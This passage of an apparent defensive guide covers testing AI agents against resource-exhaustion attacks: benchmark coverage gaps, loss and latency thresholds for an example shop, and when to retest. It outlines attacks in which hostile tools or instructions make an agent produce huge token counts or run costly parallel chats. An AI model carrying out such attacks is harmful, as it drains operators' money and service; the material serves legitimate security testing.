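| Two people assigning 115 attacks to cells independently | 86.1% agreement |
| A different model assigning 200 attacks to cells | 80.5% agreement |

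The source database is another weakness. When the authors checked their collection for 26 relevant papers cited in another survey, they found only eight. But these errors mainly affect the counts of attacks. The result for service disruption depends on what the six benchmarks measure, and all six judge the content of the output, not the resources used to produce it.

The 25% figure is less reliable because it depends on how the grid was drawn and gives every cell the same weight. If each type of attack counts equally instead, the benchmarks cover about 80%, because most published attacks try to get around safety training. The paper's claim that no public benchmark covers service disruption is also too strong, because BenchOverflow, which the paper cites as a source of attacks, measures how much plain requests can lengthen a model's answers.

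A clean result on any of the six benchmarks therefore provides almost no evidence about resource exhaustion. A hostile tool can make an agent produce tens of thousands of extra tokens and still get a harmless, correct answer, and these benchmarks wouldn't count that as a failure. The paper proposes that a benchmark for service disruption should record tokens, time, cost and correctness together, and state how much the attacker can spend and how much load the defender can handle. Even a benchmark like that couldn't show whether a particular operator's cap works.

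### Pass criteria

The owner should set the thresholds before testing starts, because it is tempting to choose ones that the results already meet. For the shop, they might be:

| What to limit | Threshold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per incident | $500 | Highest spending rate that the limits allow, multiplied by the time to stop |
| Time from the first hostile request to the last charge | 50 minutes | Timed exercises by day and at night |
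| Normal sessions that the limits stop | 0.1% | 3,000 varied normal sessions, with none stopped |
| Extra waiting time for customers during an attack | 20% | Load test at the busiest time |
| Customers refused during an attack | 1% | An attack on the cap, using a copy of the system |

The thresholds for loss and time have to be consistent. Suppose the shop has only an alert and its provider allows 40 calls at once. Running 40 of the long chats together would cost $552 an hour, so the $500 would last about 54 minutes. In the imaginary exercise, 76 minutes passed between the first hostile chat and the last charge, so the shop would fail. If it allowed only 20 chats at once, the $500 would last 109 minutes, but the shop would have to check that the new limit didn't turn customers away.

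Separate thresholds for losses and refused work also help the owner choose between defences. Zhang and colleagues' original growth limit stopped two of 1,050 normal runs and let through 4.13% of an attack's cost on average. Neither an adjusted version nor a simple cap of 20,000 input tokens per call stopped any normal runs, but the adjusted version let through 5.05% of the cost and the cap let through 26.1%. If the owner had set a threshold only for refused work, these two defences would have looked equally good.

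The system passes only if it meets every threshold on every important path. Averaging the results would let a good score for model spending hide unlimited parcel fees. The report should mark untested paths as "not tested", and the owner can't count them as passes. If the owner decides to run the system despite a failure, the report should name who accepted the risk and give a date for reviewing the decision.

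### When to test again

A result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Most changes affect only some of the tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, version or reasoning level | Model and agent tests, and the measurement of normal use |
| Price | The calculations, using the recorded token and call counts; also check that the host's cost counter uses the new price |
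| New or altered tool or skill | Hostile versions of that tool, in the full agent |
| Cap, quota or number of simultaneous calls | The overspending test, attacks just below the limit, and the count of normal sessions stopped |
| Host, framework or history policy | Code review and agent tests |
| Staff on call or recipients of alerts | The timed exercise |

A new model needs retesting even if it is cheaper or more capable, because it may follow different hostile instructions or take more steps on the same task. Testers need to recalculate the largest possible loss when a limit is raised, and recount how much normal work the limit stops when it is lowered.

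Some changes may happen without notice, such as a provider automatically raising an account's spending limit or a tool's owner starting to return longer results. The tester should therefore repeat a few inexpensive attacks every month and compare the cost of a fixed set of normal tasks with previous months. If that cost rises by more than it usually varies, something has probably changed, and the tester should find out what before deciding which larger tests to rerun.
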